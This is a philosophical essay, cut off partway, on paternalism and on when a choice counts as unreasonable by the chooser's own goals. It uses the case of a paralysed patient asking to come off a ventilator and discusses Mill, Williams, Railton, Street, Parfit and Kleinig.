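# When a person's own goals make their choice unreasonable, and who may override it

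## What it means to call a choice unreasonable by the person's own goals

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples such as governments that make motorcyclists wear helmets, rules against swimming at a public beach without a lifeguard, and a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. People who interfere in these ways often appeal to a good that everyone supposedly wants, such as health or a longer life. A different defence is that the choice is a mistake by the person's own standards, because it defeats something they care about deeply.

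A choice is unreasonable by the person's own goals when their own reasons, on balance, count against it. The term applies here to self-regarding choices, which mainly affect the person who makes them. Whether anyone else may act on the judgement is a separate question.

### The case of Mr. R.

In *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023), the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe describes a patient, Mr. R., a married man of forty-two with three children. A horse threw him during an equestrian competition, and he landed head first, shattering his first and second vertebrae. The injury paralysed him from the neck down and stopped his breathing, and he will need a wheelchair and a portable ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, once his doctors had explained his diagnosis and prognosis, he told his wife "we should let me go" and asked to have the ventilator disconnected. He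 has no cognitive impairment and has full decision-making capacity, meaning he can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision.

Two years earlier, Mr. R. had thought about this very possibility, a riding accident that left him entirely paralysed. He told his wife then that nothing mattered more to him than her and the children, and that no physical condition would ever make him prefer death.

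An intern on the case thinks the hospital should refuse his request. In her view, the trauma has distorted who he is, and he is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by. She proposes no forced treatment beyond what is already in place.

Ben-Moshe adds two complications. Mr. R. might insist on dying as soon as possible but also insist that he most values seeing his son marry next year, or finishing the novel he is writing. His present goals would then clash, and the intern could make her point without relying on the old conversation. Or he might talk the situation through over a long period, get past his first emotional reactions and still prefer to die. Ben-Moshe thinks his physicians should then concede that this may be what he really wants.

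Ben-Moshe borrowed some details from the life of the actor Christopher Reeve and invented others, including the formal request. The case therefore takes as given things that staff on a real ward would have to find out, such as whether the patient has capacity and whether his wife remembers the old conversation correctly.

### Facts, means and weights

Someone who thinks Mr. R. is making a mistake could mean any of three things. He may have his facts wrong, as he would if he believed that nobody on a ventilator ever goes home. He may have chosen a poor means to what he wants, as he would if he hoped to spare his wife distress but his death would distress her far more than his care. Or he may have given his ends the wrong weight, so that the horror of the first days counts for more than the family he has always put first. The intern's complaint is of the third kind, because the doctors have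 explained the facts and disconnecting the ventilator would certainly bring about the death Mr. R. asks for.

Outside hospitals it is often harder to tell which complaint applies. In *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s, Dworkin considers a motorcyclist who values his body but rides without a helmet. A supporter of helmet laws may think that the rider ranks freedom from the helmet above his safety, perhaps irrationally, or may equally think that he knows of the danger in the abstract but underestimates how likely it is. Accident statistics might change the mind of a rider who underestimates the danger, but not of one who knows the odds and still prefers to ride without a helmet.

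A person can have all the relevant information and still choose poor means to their goals. Ben-Moshe imagines a woman who values better health and could take a treatment that would very probably improve it, but who is so prone to errors in statistical reasoning that she will never see the treatment's value for her.

The complaint about weight leaves open whose values the critic is using. A critic might hold that bodily safety matters more than comfort, whatever the rider thinks. This is an external standard, meaning one that does not depend on the person's own values. Or the critic might hold that the rider himself ranks safety higher, in the rest of his life or whenever he reflects on it. This is an internal standard, and the choice is unreasonable by the rider's own goals only if it fails this standard. For Mr. R., it is difficult to say which of his values are his own in the relevant sense.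 Ben-Moshe's answer depends on a theory of a person's "true" and "ideal" selves.

### Unreasonable, irrational, unwise, immoral

A choice is irrational if the person draws a conclusion that the evidence does not support, or judges one option best and takes another. These faults in reasoning often lead to unreasonable choices, but not always. A patient who refuses an operation because of a horoscope reasons badly, but the refusal may still suit his goals if he would rather spend his last months at home. Mr. R. may reason without error from how his life looks to him in the first week and still choose unreasonably.

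A choice is unwise when it goes against ordinary prudence. A rider who goes without a helmet because he loves the wind in his hair, and would still love it however much he thought about it, may be unwise without being unreasonable. A doctor who finds a patient's decision unwise has so far compared it only with a general standard or with her own priorities.

Immorality concerns what people owe to others. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), treated rashness and overspending as folly, and as morally wrong only when they breach a duty to someone else. A man whose extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts may deserve punishment for what he has done to his creditors, but not for the extravagance itself. Similarly, the claim that Mr. R. owes it to his children to stay alive is a moral complaint, and acting on it would protect the children rather than him. The intern's argument also involves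 the children, but as people whose company matters to Mr. R.'s own life. They give him what philosophers call a self-regarding reason, a reason based on what an act would do for his own life.

### Weak and strong, soft and hard

Mill also proposed the best-known principle against paternalism, the liberty principle. He held that only the prevention of harm to others can justify compelling an adult, and that the adult's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". In his view, other people have good reason to argue with, persuade or plead with someone who could have a happier life, but they may not force them.

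Mill then described an apparent exception, in which someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". But where there is only a risk of harm, the bystander should warn the man and let him judge whether crossing is worth it, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that keeps him from reflecting properly.

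Seizing the man at the bridge is the standard example of soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that are involuntary or uninformed. In *Paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1998) sets the threshold at choices that are not "substantially voluntary". Hard paternalism interferes with voluntary and informed choices too. If the man knows the state of the bridge and means to die, a hard paternalist might still hold him back, but a soft paternalist must let him pass once sure that he knows and is choosing freely.

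Weak paternalism corrects the means a person chooses to reach their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of forcing someone to wear a seat belt when they really prefer safety to convenience. Strong paternalism corrects the ends themselves, as when the state makes a rider wear a helmet even though he really does prefer feeling the wind to being safe.

Writers do not use these labels consistently. Jessica Begon notes in *Recent Work on Paternalism* that some use "soft" paternalism to mean helping people towards goals they have set themselves, while others call this weak, loose or means paternalism. Weak and soft paternalists can disagree about the same case. If a driver prefers safety and knows the risk but leaves the seat belt off out of laziness, a weak paternalist has grounds to step in, while a soft paternalist has few or none, depending on how much voluntariness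 requires. Begon reports that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, since few decisions are wholly free of pressure, ignorance, emotional disturbance, bad reasoning and haste.

Refusing Mr. R.'s request looks like strong paternalism, because the intern rejects his current preference for death over life, and like hard paternalism, because Mr. R. is informed and has capacity. Ben-Moshe questions both labels. He argues that weak paternalism is easier to defend because it serves what the person really wants, and that the intern can claim to be doing the same. He also argues that a choice that conflicts with a person's settled values is not fully their own, so blocking it could count as soft paternalism on a slightly wider definition.

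The wider definition has a drawback. Ben-Moshe stipulates that none of Feinberg's defects distorts Mr. R.'s decision, but he also allows that Mr. R. may be too preoccupied with recent events to think his way back to his deeper values. That sounds much like Mill's "absorption". If the preoccupation is that severe, ordinary soft paternalism already covers the case. If it is milder, the wider definition counts interference with an informed and voluntary choice as "soft", even though the liberty principle protects such choices.

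### The judgements an override depends on

Before the intern may override Mr. R.'s actual choice, she has to get six judgements right, and the later ones mostly build on the earlier ones.

1. She must choose a standard. If her real objection is that life is always worth living, she is using an external standard, and what Mr. R. said two years ago is beside the point.
2. She must identify the goals that count. A deep goal is central to a person's values and aims, stable over time and endorsed by the person on reflection. Mr. R. said one thing before the accident and another after it, and she has to show that the earlier commitment is still his.
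3. She must show a conflict between the choice and those goals. A man who puts his family first might believe that he serves them by dying. His further remark, that he would never prefer death, leaves less room for that reading.
4. She must deal with the presumption of rational capacity, the rule that a person can run their own life until someone shows otherwise. Nobody has shown otherwise about Mr. R., so she needs an argument that holds against a competent man.
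5. She, or whoever acts, must have standing, which is the authority to intervene and is distinct from being right. His wife has known him for years and heard the earlier statement; the intern met him this week.
6. She must pick a fitting response. Between deferring, which lets his actual choice settle the matter, and overriding it for good lie argument, delay and another conversation in a month's time.

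An error in any of these judgements can make the override unjustified, and confidence that all of them are right falls as their number grows. Someone who gives each of six independent judgements a 90 per cent chance of being right should give all six together about 53 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because the judgements are not independent. An intern who misreads Mr. R.'s goals will probably misread the conflict as well. Standing is also a moral question, so there is no frequency to estimate for it.

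### From "your choice defeats your goals" to "so I may stop you"

If the intern is right about the standard, the goals and the conflict, she has shown that dying now is a mistake by Mr. R.'s own measure. "So I may stop you" is a claim about what one adult may do to another, and it needs a further premise, roughly that anyone may block an adult's choice whenever it defeats that adult's goals. In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin considers a similar premise, that if nobody else's interests suffer, whether others may do something to a person depends only on whether it benefits that person. He finds this very implausible because it ignores the means, and a good that someone asks for differs from the same good forced on them.

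Daniel Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, gives an example with lower stakes. Fatima loves loud live music. Her doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within the year unless she wears earplugs at shows, but she has ignored them. Tonight she wants to see the band Napalm Death. Going without earplugs could end her enjoyment of live music, so her choice plainly works against her own goal. But it doesn't follow that a friend may lock her in for the evening.

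Philosophers disagree about the reasons against interfering with such a choice. Dworkin, in the early essay, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that people know their own lives better than outsiders do and care about them more, so interference will usually go wrong. That supports a presumption against interfering, which a clear enough case could defeat. The second is that being able to choose is a good in itself, however foolish the choice, and that coercing people for their own benefit denies them the status of independent agents.

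*Paternalism and Irrationality* (2012), a student paper from an MIT philosophy of law course, illustrates the point with a chess master who sits beside a weaker player. Whenever she is about to blunder, he forces her to make the move she would have chosen if she understood the game as well as he does. She wins, but the game is no longer worth playing for her. The analogy fits Fatima better than Mr. R., who would not live to learn from a blunder, and the student makes an exception for irrational choices that end in death or severe brain damage.

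A person's goals may also include choosing freely. Begon, drawing on Arneson, notes that some people's settled values favor impulsive decisions over careful deliberation. Holding them to what they would choose after long thought defeats one of their goals to serve the rest.

Others object to overriding a person's choice on grounds of rights. Arneson describes an argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its results are good overall. Some philosophers hold that the distinctive wrong of paternalism is treating the person's well-being as a reason to act at all, because something about that person's situation excludes that reason. Kyle van Oosterum's *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) rejects this strategy and offers an account that does not rely on exclusion. The dispute matters for Mr. R because a benefit as large as saving his life might justify refusing him, but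 only if his well-being can count as a reason.

Ben-Moshe offers no specific justification for overriding patients on these grounds, and he acknowledges that the risks of permitting it may outweigh the benefits.

Sometimes the person supplies the missing premise. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and refuse any later order to free him. His crew may ignore his pleas because he told them to guard against that change of mind. Mr. R. told his wife what he would never prefer, but he did not ask anyone to hold him to it.

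## Why a person's own goals are taken as the standard

The intern who wants to refuse Mr. R.'s request needs a standard to judge it by. As Conly notes in *Moral Paternalism* (2018), most defenders of paternalist policies measure people's welfare by those people's own goals, but they have mostly considered health and money and overlooked the moral values that most people also want to live by. The argument for using the person's goals as the standard has three premises.

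1. A choice is unreasonable only if the chooser's own reasons, on balance, count against it.
2. When a choice is self-regarding, the reasons that count against it are self-regarding reasons, which concern the chooser's own life.
3. A person's self-regarding reasons depend on their network of goals, meaning their values, aims and commitments together with the priorities and dependencies among them.
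4. So a self-regarding choice is unreasonable only if it conflicts with the chooser's network of goals.

Suppose a cellist is thinking of taking up boxing, which could damage her hands. If she has built her life around the cello and merely wants some exercise, the risk gives her a strong reason to pick another sport. That reason is much weaker if she plays only to please her parents and has wanted to box since childhood. The connections between her goals also matter, because an injury would set back several at once if playing pays her rent and most of her friends are in the orchestra.

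The conclusion follows only if "depend on" in premise 3 means that all of the cellist's self-regarding reasons come from her network of goals. If goals were only one influence on her reasons, something else, such as the plain badness of broken fingers, might make boxing unreasonable for her even if it suited every goal she had. Most of the controversy is about whether all her self-regarding reasons do come from that network.

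### Reasons against a choice and reasons for it

Premise 1 mostly states what "unreasonable" means. It concerns the reasons a person has, which can differ from the reasons they think they have. Anyone who denies the premise must hold that a choice can be unreasonable for a person who has no good reason to avoid it, and it is hard to see what calling the choice unreasonable would then mean.

Premise 2 needs more care. Ben-Moshe describes a doctor who gives a Jehovah's Witness blood during an operation, although the patient has refused it on religious grounds. The doctor judges the refusal mistaken by the standards of a society that generally rejects such beliefs. The refusal is self-regarding because it mainly affects the patient's own body, but he refuses because he believes God commands it. If only self-regarding reasons could be weighed, he would have little to set against his health.

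The premise is more plausible if it covers only the reasons against a choice. Someone who claims to be interfering for the patient's own good has to point to something in the patient's life that the choice would damage. The patient can defend the choice with any reason he has, including loyalty to his God or to other people. Some reasons concern nobody's life in particular, such as that it is a shame to waste a rare talent. A teacher who forces a gifted pianist to practise for that reason is acting for the sake of music rather than for the pianist's own good.

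### Williams on internal reasons

The best-known defence of the link between reasons and goals is *Internal and external reasons* by the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1981). Williams distinguishes two readings of the sentence "she has a reason to do this". On the internal reading, the sentence is true only if doing it would serve some motive of hers. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Besides desires, Williams counts loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction, ways of evaluating things and long-term projects as motives, and he thinks none of them need be selfish.

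Williams illustrates a mistake about reasons with a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he has none, because drinking it would not give him what he wants. If he drinks it, he acts rationally given his false belief. A person can therefore choose against their own reasons without reasoning badly.

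People can also have reasons they don't know about, since they may be unaware of one of their own motives or of a fact that would move them if they knew it. Williams adds that the fact must be fairly closely related to what the person is doing. If it is remote, it is more natural to say that they would have a reason if they knew.

In later work he summed up the idea by saying that a person has a reason to act only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to the action from motives they already have. He understands deliberation broadly, to include finding means to an end, arranging goals in time so that they can all be met, deciding which of two conflicting goals matters more, and working out what would satisfy a vague wish, such as the wish for an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination, since someone may stop wanting a thing once they picture in detail what having it would be like.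 So a critic who works only from the person's own motives can still say that the person has given their ends the wrong weight, which is the intern's complaint about Mr. R.

Williams then asks whether there are any external reasons. He uses Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If, as his family might say, he has a reason to enlist anyway, he ought to be able to come to believe this and act on it. A stirring speech might persuade him, but the family's claim requires that he come to believe it by considering the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that correct deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist. But deliberation has to start from some motive, and the example assumes that Owen has none that would lead him towards the army. If he did have one,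 the reason would be internal.

Williams concludes that external claims are false, incoherent or misleading ways of saying something else. Owen's family may call him selfish or imprudent, and may think things would be better if he enlisted. But Williams calls their suggestion that he is irrational "bluff".

The weak point is the assumption that a person can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating from motives they already have. The philosopher John McDowell replied that people sometimes come to see reasons correctly through upbringing or something like a conversion, without any argument that would have moved them before. Williams accepts that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He regards this vagueness as a merit because practical reasoning is open-ended. But it is a problem for anyone deciding whether to interfere, because a critic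 with a broad enough idea of deliberation can claim that almost any motives could lead to almost any conclusion. Ben-Moshe tries to limit this by separating people who could come to accept the critic's standard through deliberation from people who would first need a nonrational conversion. He thinks interference respects a person's authority over their own values only if they could reach the standard by deliberating.

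### Railton's better-informed adviser

A second way of tying reasons to goals starts from what is good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for me if I desire it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how philosophers came to revise it. I might want a strong drug because I don't know its long-term effects, so the theory should count only the desires I would have if I were informed. I might also fail to understand the information, so this informed version of me would need greater mental powers, and may also need to have experienced the alternatives and to reason well from ends to means.

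Each addition makes the imagined person less like me. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. That self may long to work on a hard problem, but this has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. He imagines an actual person, A, and A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no defects in his reasoning about means. A+ then considers what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual situation. On this view, a person's good is roughly what he would want himself to seek "if he knew what he were doing".

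Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so it would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how much Lonnie dislikes clear fluids and how soon they would help, and he would want Lonnie to want them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition, drinks clear fluids and recovers. Railton attributes the difference to Tad's wants matching his interests better than Lonnie's did. Even if Lonnie became convinced that his craving reflected his interests, the milk would still make him feel worse.

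In Railton's view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's recommendation, not because of the recommendation itself. These facts include Lonnie's dehydration, his existing tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones. Because such facts differ between people, so do their interests. On this theory, a person can strongly want something that isn't in their interest, and can be sincerely mistaken about which of their wants are.

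### Street's test of coherence

Lonnie is mistaken about the facts, but people also make mistakes that no further fact would correct. The philosopher Sharon Street offers a test that covers these. As Ben-Moshe reports it, a person's judgement that something is a reason for them is correct if and only if it can withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of their other evaluative judgements in reflective equilibrium. People reach reflective equilibrium by adjusting their judgements until they fit together.

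A man might stay in the family firm because his late father wanted him to, even though he dislikes the work. He has told his own children that a parent's wishes should never decide a child's career, and he thought less of a friend who gave up medicine to please his mother. He knows every relevant fact about the firm and himself. But his judgement that his father's wish is a reason to stay fails when he checks it against what he believes about everybody else. By Street's test, which relies only on values he already holds, he is wrong about his own reasons.

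He could restore consistency by leaving the firm, or by deciding that he was too hard on his friend and that parents' wishes do matter. Which judgement he should revise depends on how strongly he holds each one and how much else in his life rests on it. So applying Street's test requires knowing how the man's values rank and depend on one another, as well as what they are.

Williams, Railton and Street each describe a different way a person can go wrong, and a critic may need all three. The petrol drinker needs a fact about his immediate situation, Lonnie needs a fuller understanding of his body, and the man in the family firm needs to compare his judgements with one another. Each correction starts from something the person already cares about.

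### Objections to full information

Railton's adviser has attracted the most criticism, much of it from the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati. One of Rosati's objections is that a person may not care what their adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, uses the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser has to feel empathy with them to appreciate how uncomfortable this makes them. She may have no empathy herself, and then she may not care about the adviser's wishes. Norlin compares her to a chocolate-hater who is told to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

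The pie is a weak comparison because Railton's adviser considers the actual person's tastes and would not recommend chocolate to someone who hates it. The tactless friend is a better test. Her adviser might point out that she will soon be lonely, which she can mind even without empathy. If she would not mind, the adviser has no concern of hers to appeal to. Rosati's own position is more moderate than the pie suggests. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed standpoint can have authority for us as long as it addresses the concerns that made us seek it.

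Rosati makes the related objection that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, even though a person's ideal of who they want to become may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can be treated as part of the person's motives. If a miser wishes he were generous, that wish belongs among his motives, and his adviser can take it into account.

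Sobel and Rosati also argue that nobody could be fully informed in the required sense. Norlin explains the difficulty using ice cream flavors as a contrast. Choosing licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, so they can compare the two. But someone deciding whether to become alert to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that no settled personality would remain to prefer one.

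Sobel considers two ways round this problem, both outlined in gwern's summary *Against utilitarianism* on the forum LessWrong. First, the adviser might live each possible life in turn and remember them all, but then he could never learn what a sheltered life is like for someone who has known nothing else. Second, he might forget each life before starting the next, but then he would make a separate judgement from within each life and still need some way to combine them.

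Several replies lower the requirement. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing. Among the other philosophers' responses collected in Gwern's summary, Mark Murphy thinks that a theory that requires less information might escape the criticism. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do in ordinary life. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must live a life to judge it, since knowing the facts about it may be enough. A commenter on the same page adds that if equally good advisers recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable.

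These replies give up on ranking every life a person could lead, but a critic of a single choice rarely needs such a ranking. We can know that Lonnie should not drink the milk without knowing whether he would have been happier as a monk. Railton argues that there are fairly definite answers to how a person's desires would change if a few of their beliefs changed, and the critic usually needs only those answers. The objection is stronger when the choice would transform the person. Mr. R. is choosing between death and a life whose pleasures he may not yet be able to imagine, so what a better-informed Mr. R. would want is much less certain than what a better-informed Lonnie would want.

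Shemmer raises a different problem. The adviser's own desires are not supposed to settle what is good for the actual person, so he needs some standard for adjusting them. Suppose he has come to enjoy fine wine. He might advise his actual self not to buy it, because someone with an untrained palate would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. That advice already relies on an idea of what makes the other's life better, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Asking the adviser to be benevolent is just as circular, since benevolence means promoting someone's well-being. Shemmer finds that only one of four readings of Railton's theory is coherent and determinate, and that reading clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being. More recently, Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, also argues that the theory cannot easily achieve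 everything Railton wants from it.

The circularity matters less to someone who uses the adviser to check a choice rather than to define well-being. Shemmer proposes that the adviser should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, or that someone they reasonably trust could see is justified. This rules out an adviser who has converted to a religion, though the evidence did not require it, and now wants his actual self to convert too. Advice that meets the condition will mostly start from what the person already values, as it does for Williams and Street.

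David Enoch asks why anyone who bases value on a person's responses should want to improve those responses. A reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and we would have no reason to check the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why only their informed desires should do so.

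Railton has at least a partial answer. People who wonder whether something is really good for them usually worry that they know too little about it or have been drawn in by a few striking features. They would worry less if they learned that they would still want it with full information, and if they learned that they wouldn't, they would count that against acting on the desire. Their reason to correct their desires therefore comes from a wish they already have, not to act in ignorance. This would not persuade someone without that wish, but few people lack it. Someone about to drink what they think is gin, for example, would want to know if the bottle contained petrol.

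### Goods that do not depend on goals

Defenders of an external standard think that some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. In *Respect for autonomy*, the psychiatrist Brent Kious (2016) rejects the view that autonomous people determine what is best for them through their desires and goals. On that view, if an autonomous person with diabetes decides not to take insulin, taking it is not in their best interest. Kious thinks autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good, even when it seems to depend only on their aims. He argues that the view seems true because questions of paternalism usually arise about private decisions, where we tend to overlook the constraints on a person's good.

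Someone who uses an internal standard can agree with much of this. Williams and Railton also hold that people can be mistaken about what their aims give them reason to do. If a man refuses insulin but wants to see his grandchildren grow up, an internal standard is enough to show that his choice conflicts with his own network of goals. The disagreement is over a patient whose refusal would fit all his goals even after full reflection.

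Williams discusses almost the same case, in which a person needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health. Williams accepts that this person has no reason to take the medicine if his denial rests on no false belief and no deliberation would change it. But he stresses that these are strong assumptions, which we seldom think we know to be true. People who say that such a patient has a reason to take his medicine often believe that at some level he must want to be well, so they are making an internal claim, though an optimistic one.

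Someone who accepts Williams's position can also accept Kious's conclusion about welfare, because Kious writes about what is good for a patient and Williams about what a patient has reason to do. Insulin might be good for someone who has no reason to take it. To refute premise 3, a defender of an external standard must show both that some benefits don't depend on a person's goals and that those benefits give the person reasons to act.

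This also applies to objective-list theories, which hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not the person wants them. A standard example comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which imagines a man who is intelligent enough to solve hard mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. A list theorist will think he is missing most of what makes a life good. Rawls first looked for some hidden condition that might explain the man, but was prepared to accept that counting grass is good for him.

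The main complaint against such lists is that what they count as good for a person can be foreign to that person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person's own. Sarch (2010) rejects the related view that something can make a person's life better only if the person is capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this view succeeds. If he is right, friendship might improve the life of someone who could never care about friends. It would still be odd to call that person unreasonable for neglecting friends, since no amount of thought would lead them to see the point of having them.

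People who reject objective lists still have to explain why a life of cruelty or idle vulgarity seems bad. Railton admits that on his theory some people might have interests in things that others find repulsive. He would rather call these things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than insist that they could never be good for anyone, because some people might be made in such a way that they need unattractive things to flourish. An objective list could also provide evidence under an internal standard. If nearly everyone who is well informed wants friendship and knowledge, then someone's giving them up is evidence, though not proof, that the choice conflicts with that person's goals.

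### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He does not think that Tuesday's pain will hurt less or that somebody else will suffer it, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought the preference plainly irrational, because the day a pain occurs is no reason to care less about it.

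A defender of the internal standard might say that the man's choice does conflict with his goals, since on Tuesday he will want very much for the pain to stop. This reply works only if the goals he will have later count against what he wants now. Parfit can stipulate that on every other day the man gives his Tuesday goals no weight.

In a 2009 paper, Street defended indifference to future Tuesdays. She accepted that a man who doesn't care about pain on those days would have no reason to avoid it if his values really were coherent. She argued that this seems less absurd once we imagine in detail what a creature with such values would be like, rather than someone like us with one strange habit.

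Many readers cannot accept this. Anyone who is sure that the man has a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday must reject premise 3 as a claim about every possible person. This has little effect on actual disputes, because such preferences are rare. If a patient insisted on having painful procedures on Tuesdays, his doctor would do well to ask whether he had an ordinary reason, such as a religious belief about the day or a daughter who was free to visit then.

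### Goals shaped by deprivation

A far more common problem is goals that people form because they have never had better options. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time may learn to want very little, so that satisfying their wants hides how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women she met in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh in India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

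This example fits an internal standard quite well. Williams and Railton allow a person's reasons to change through new information and a more vivid sense of the alternatives, and the women learned that other ways of living were possible. The women presumably wanted healthy children before the programme began, so their demand for clean water could follow from goals they already had.

Someone who learns about the alternatives and still wants little is a harder case. Railton's adviser starts from the actual person's constitution, so if deprivation has shaped that person deeply enough, it may also shape the adviser's recommendations. A defender of the internal standard could discount any goal that the person would disown on learning how they came to have it. This still relies on the person's own reaction. It would cover a woman who was dismayed to realise that she never wanted schooling because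 everyone had told her it was not for girls, but not a woman who realised the same thing and didn't mind.

The second woman may well still be missing something valuable, as a defender of an external standard can object, but that doesn't make her choices unreasonable. The fault may lie with those who kept her out of school, and one can call her treatment unjust without claiming that she is making a mistake. The obvious remedy is to open a school that she is free to attend, which doesn't require anyone to override her choice. The objection is stronger against using people's satisfaction to measure how well a society treats them than against using their goals to judge whether their choices are reasonable.

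### Necessary and sufficient

The argument's conclusion is that a self-regarding choice is unreasonable *only if* it conflicts with the chooser's network of goals. The premises do not show that such a conflict is enough to make a choice unreasonable, though people sometimes read the argument that way. A choice can conflict with one of the chooser's goals without being unreasonable.

Nearly every choice conflicts with some goal. A nurse who takes night shifts to pay for her daughter's education gives up sleep and her place in a choir, both of which she values. Williams makes the general point that a person can have reason to do many things that they have stronger reasons not to do. A critic must therefore show that the choice goes against the person's network of goals on balance, given the priorities among them.

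Some goals also give no reason, because they rest on a false belief. If a man is saving for a cure that does not exist, spending the money on a holiday conflicts with his goal but is not unreasonable. Premise 2 limits only the reasons against a choice, so a person may have other kinds of reasons for it that outweigh the damage to their own life. The Jehovah's Witness might agree that dying will prevent everything he hoped to do in the next thirty years and still refuse the blood out of obedience.

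Whether a choice must conflict with a person's goals to be unreasonable matters most to people who want to protect the choice. Someone who says "this suits her goals, so it can't be unreasonable" relies on premise 3, and Parfit's example and objective-list theories threaten that defence. The intern instead argues that Mr. R.'s choice is unreasonable because it conflicts, on balance, with what he cares about. If some goods did not depend on a person's goals, they would add to her grounds for criticising him, unless one of them favoured his choice. Her argument fails if his commitment to his family rests on a false belief, or if he has a stronger reason for dying that she has overlooked.

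## Deciding which goals are deep and which still count

Suppose Mr. R.'s commitment to his family doesn't rest on a false belief, and the intern hasn't overlooked a stronger reason he might have for dying. She still has to show that the commitment is deeper than his wish to die, and that what he said two years ago has any authority over what he wants now.

### Three tests of depth

A deep goal is central to a person's network of goals, stable over time and endorsed on reflection. A goal is more central the more else would have to change if the person gave it up. Beekeeping is more central for a professional, who would lose her income and her reason for living where she does if she stopped, than for an amateur, who would get her weekends back. Stability can be checked against the person's past. Endorsement depends on what the person thinks of the goal after careful thought, including whether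 they are glad that it moves them.

A goal can pass one of these tests and still be shallow. Someone may prefer the left side of the bed for fifty years. A heavy drinker may arrange every day around alcohol while wishing he didn't. People often abandon sincere New Year's resolutions by February.

The tests can also pick out different goals in the same person. Suppose a mountain guide has climbed since he was sixteen. Climbing pays his rent, most of his friends are climbers, and he chose his village for its cliffs. His daughter was born four months ago, and whenever he thinks about it, he says that being there while she grows up matters more to him than any summit. He has now signed up for an expedition on a mountain where one climber in thirty dies. The expedition serves his central and stable goal, which is climbing, but endangers the goal he endorses, which is being there for his daughter.

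Neither goal passes all three tests, so on a strict reading of the definition, a friend who wants to stop him cannot claim to be protecting a deep goal. That may seem too strict, since the new goal is as old as it could be. But anyone who relaxes the stability test for the guide should also relax it for Mr. R., whose wish to die is only a few days old and also began with a life-changing event.

It is also unclear how long a goal must last to be stable. Davies (2017), in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift*, notes that a minimum period would not settle the question, because a person might hold an outlook for longer than that and still be bound to abandon it later.

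### Kleinig's argument from integrity

In *Paternalism* (1983), John Kleinig defended some interference on the grounds that some of a person's goals are deeper than others. Pope's doctoral dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), cites him as one of the few philosophers to have defended hard paternalism at length.

Kleinig starts from the complaint that paternalism violates people's integrity because their choices express who they are. He replies that desires belonging to the lasting projects that shape a person's life express who they are much more than passing desires they rank low. When acting on a passing desire would endanger a lasting project, interference need not violate the person's integrity and may help preserve it, because it frustrates a desire they care little about and protects what they care about most.

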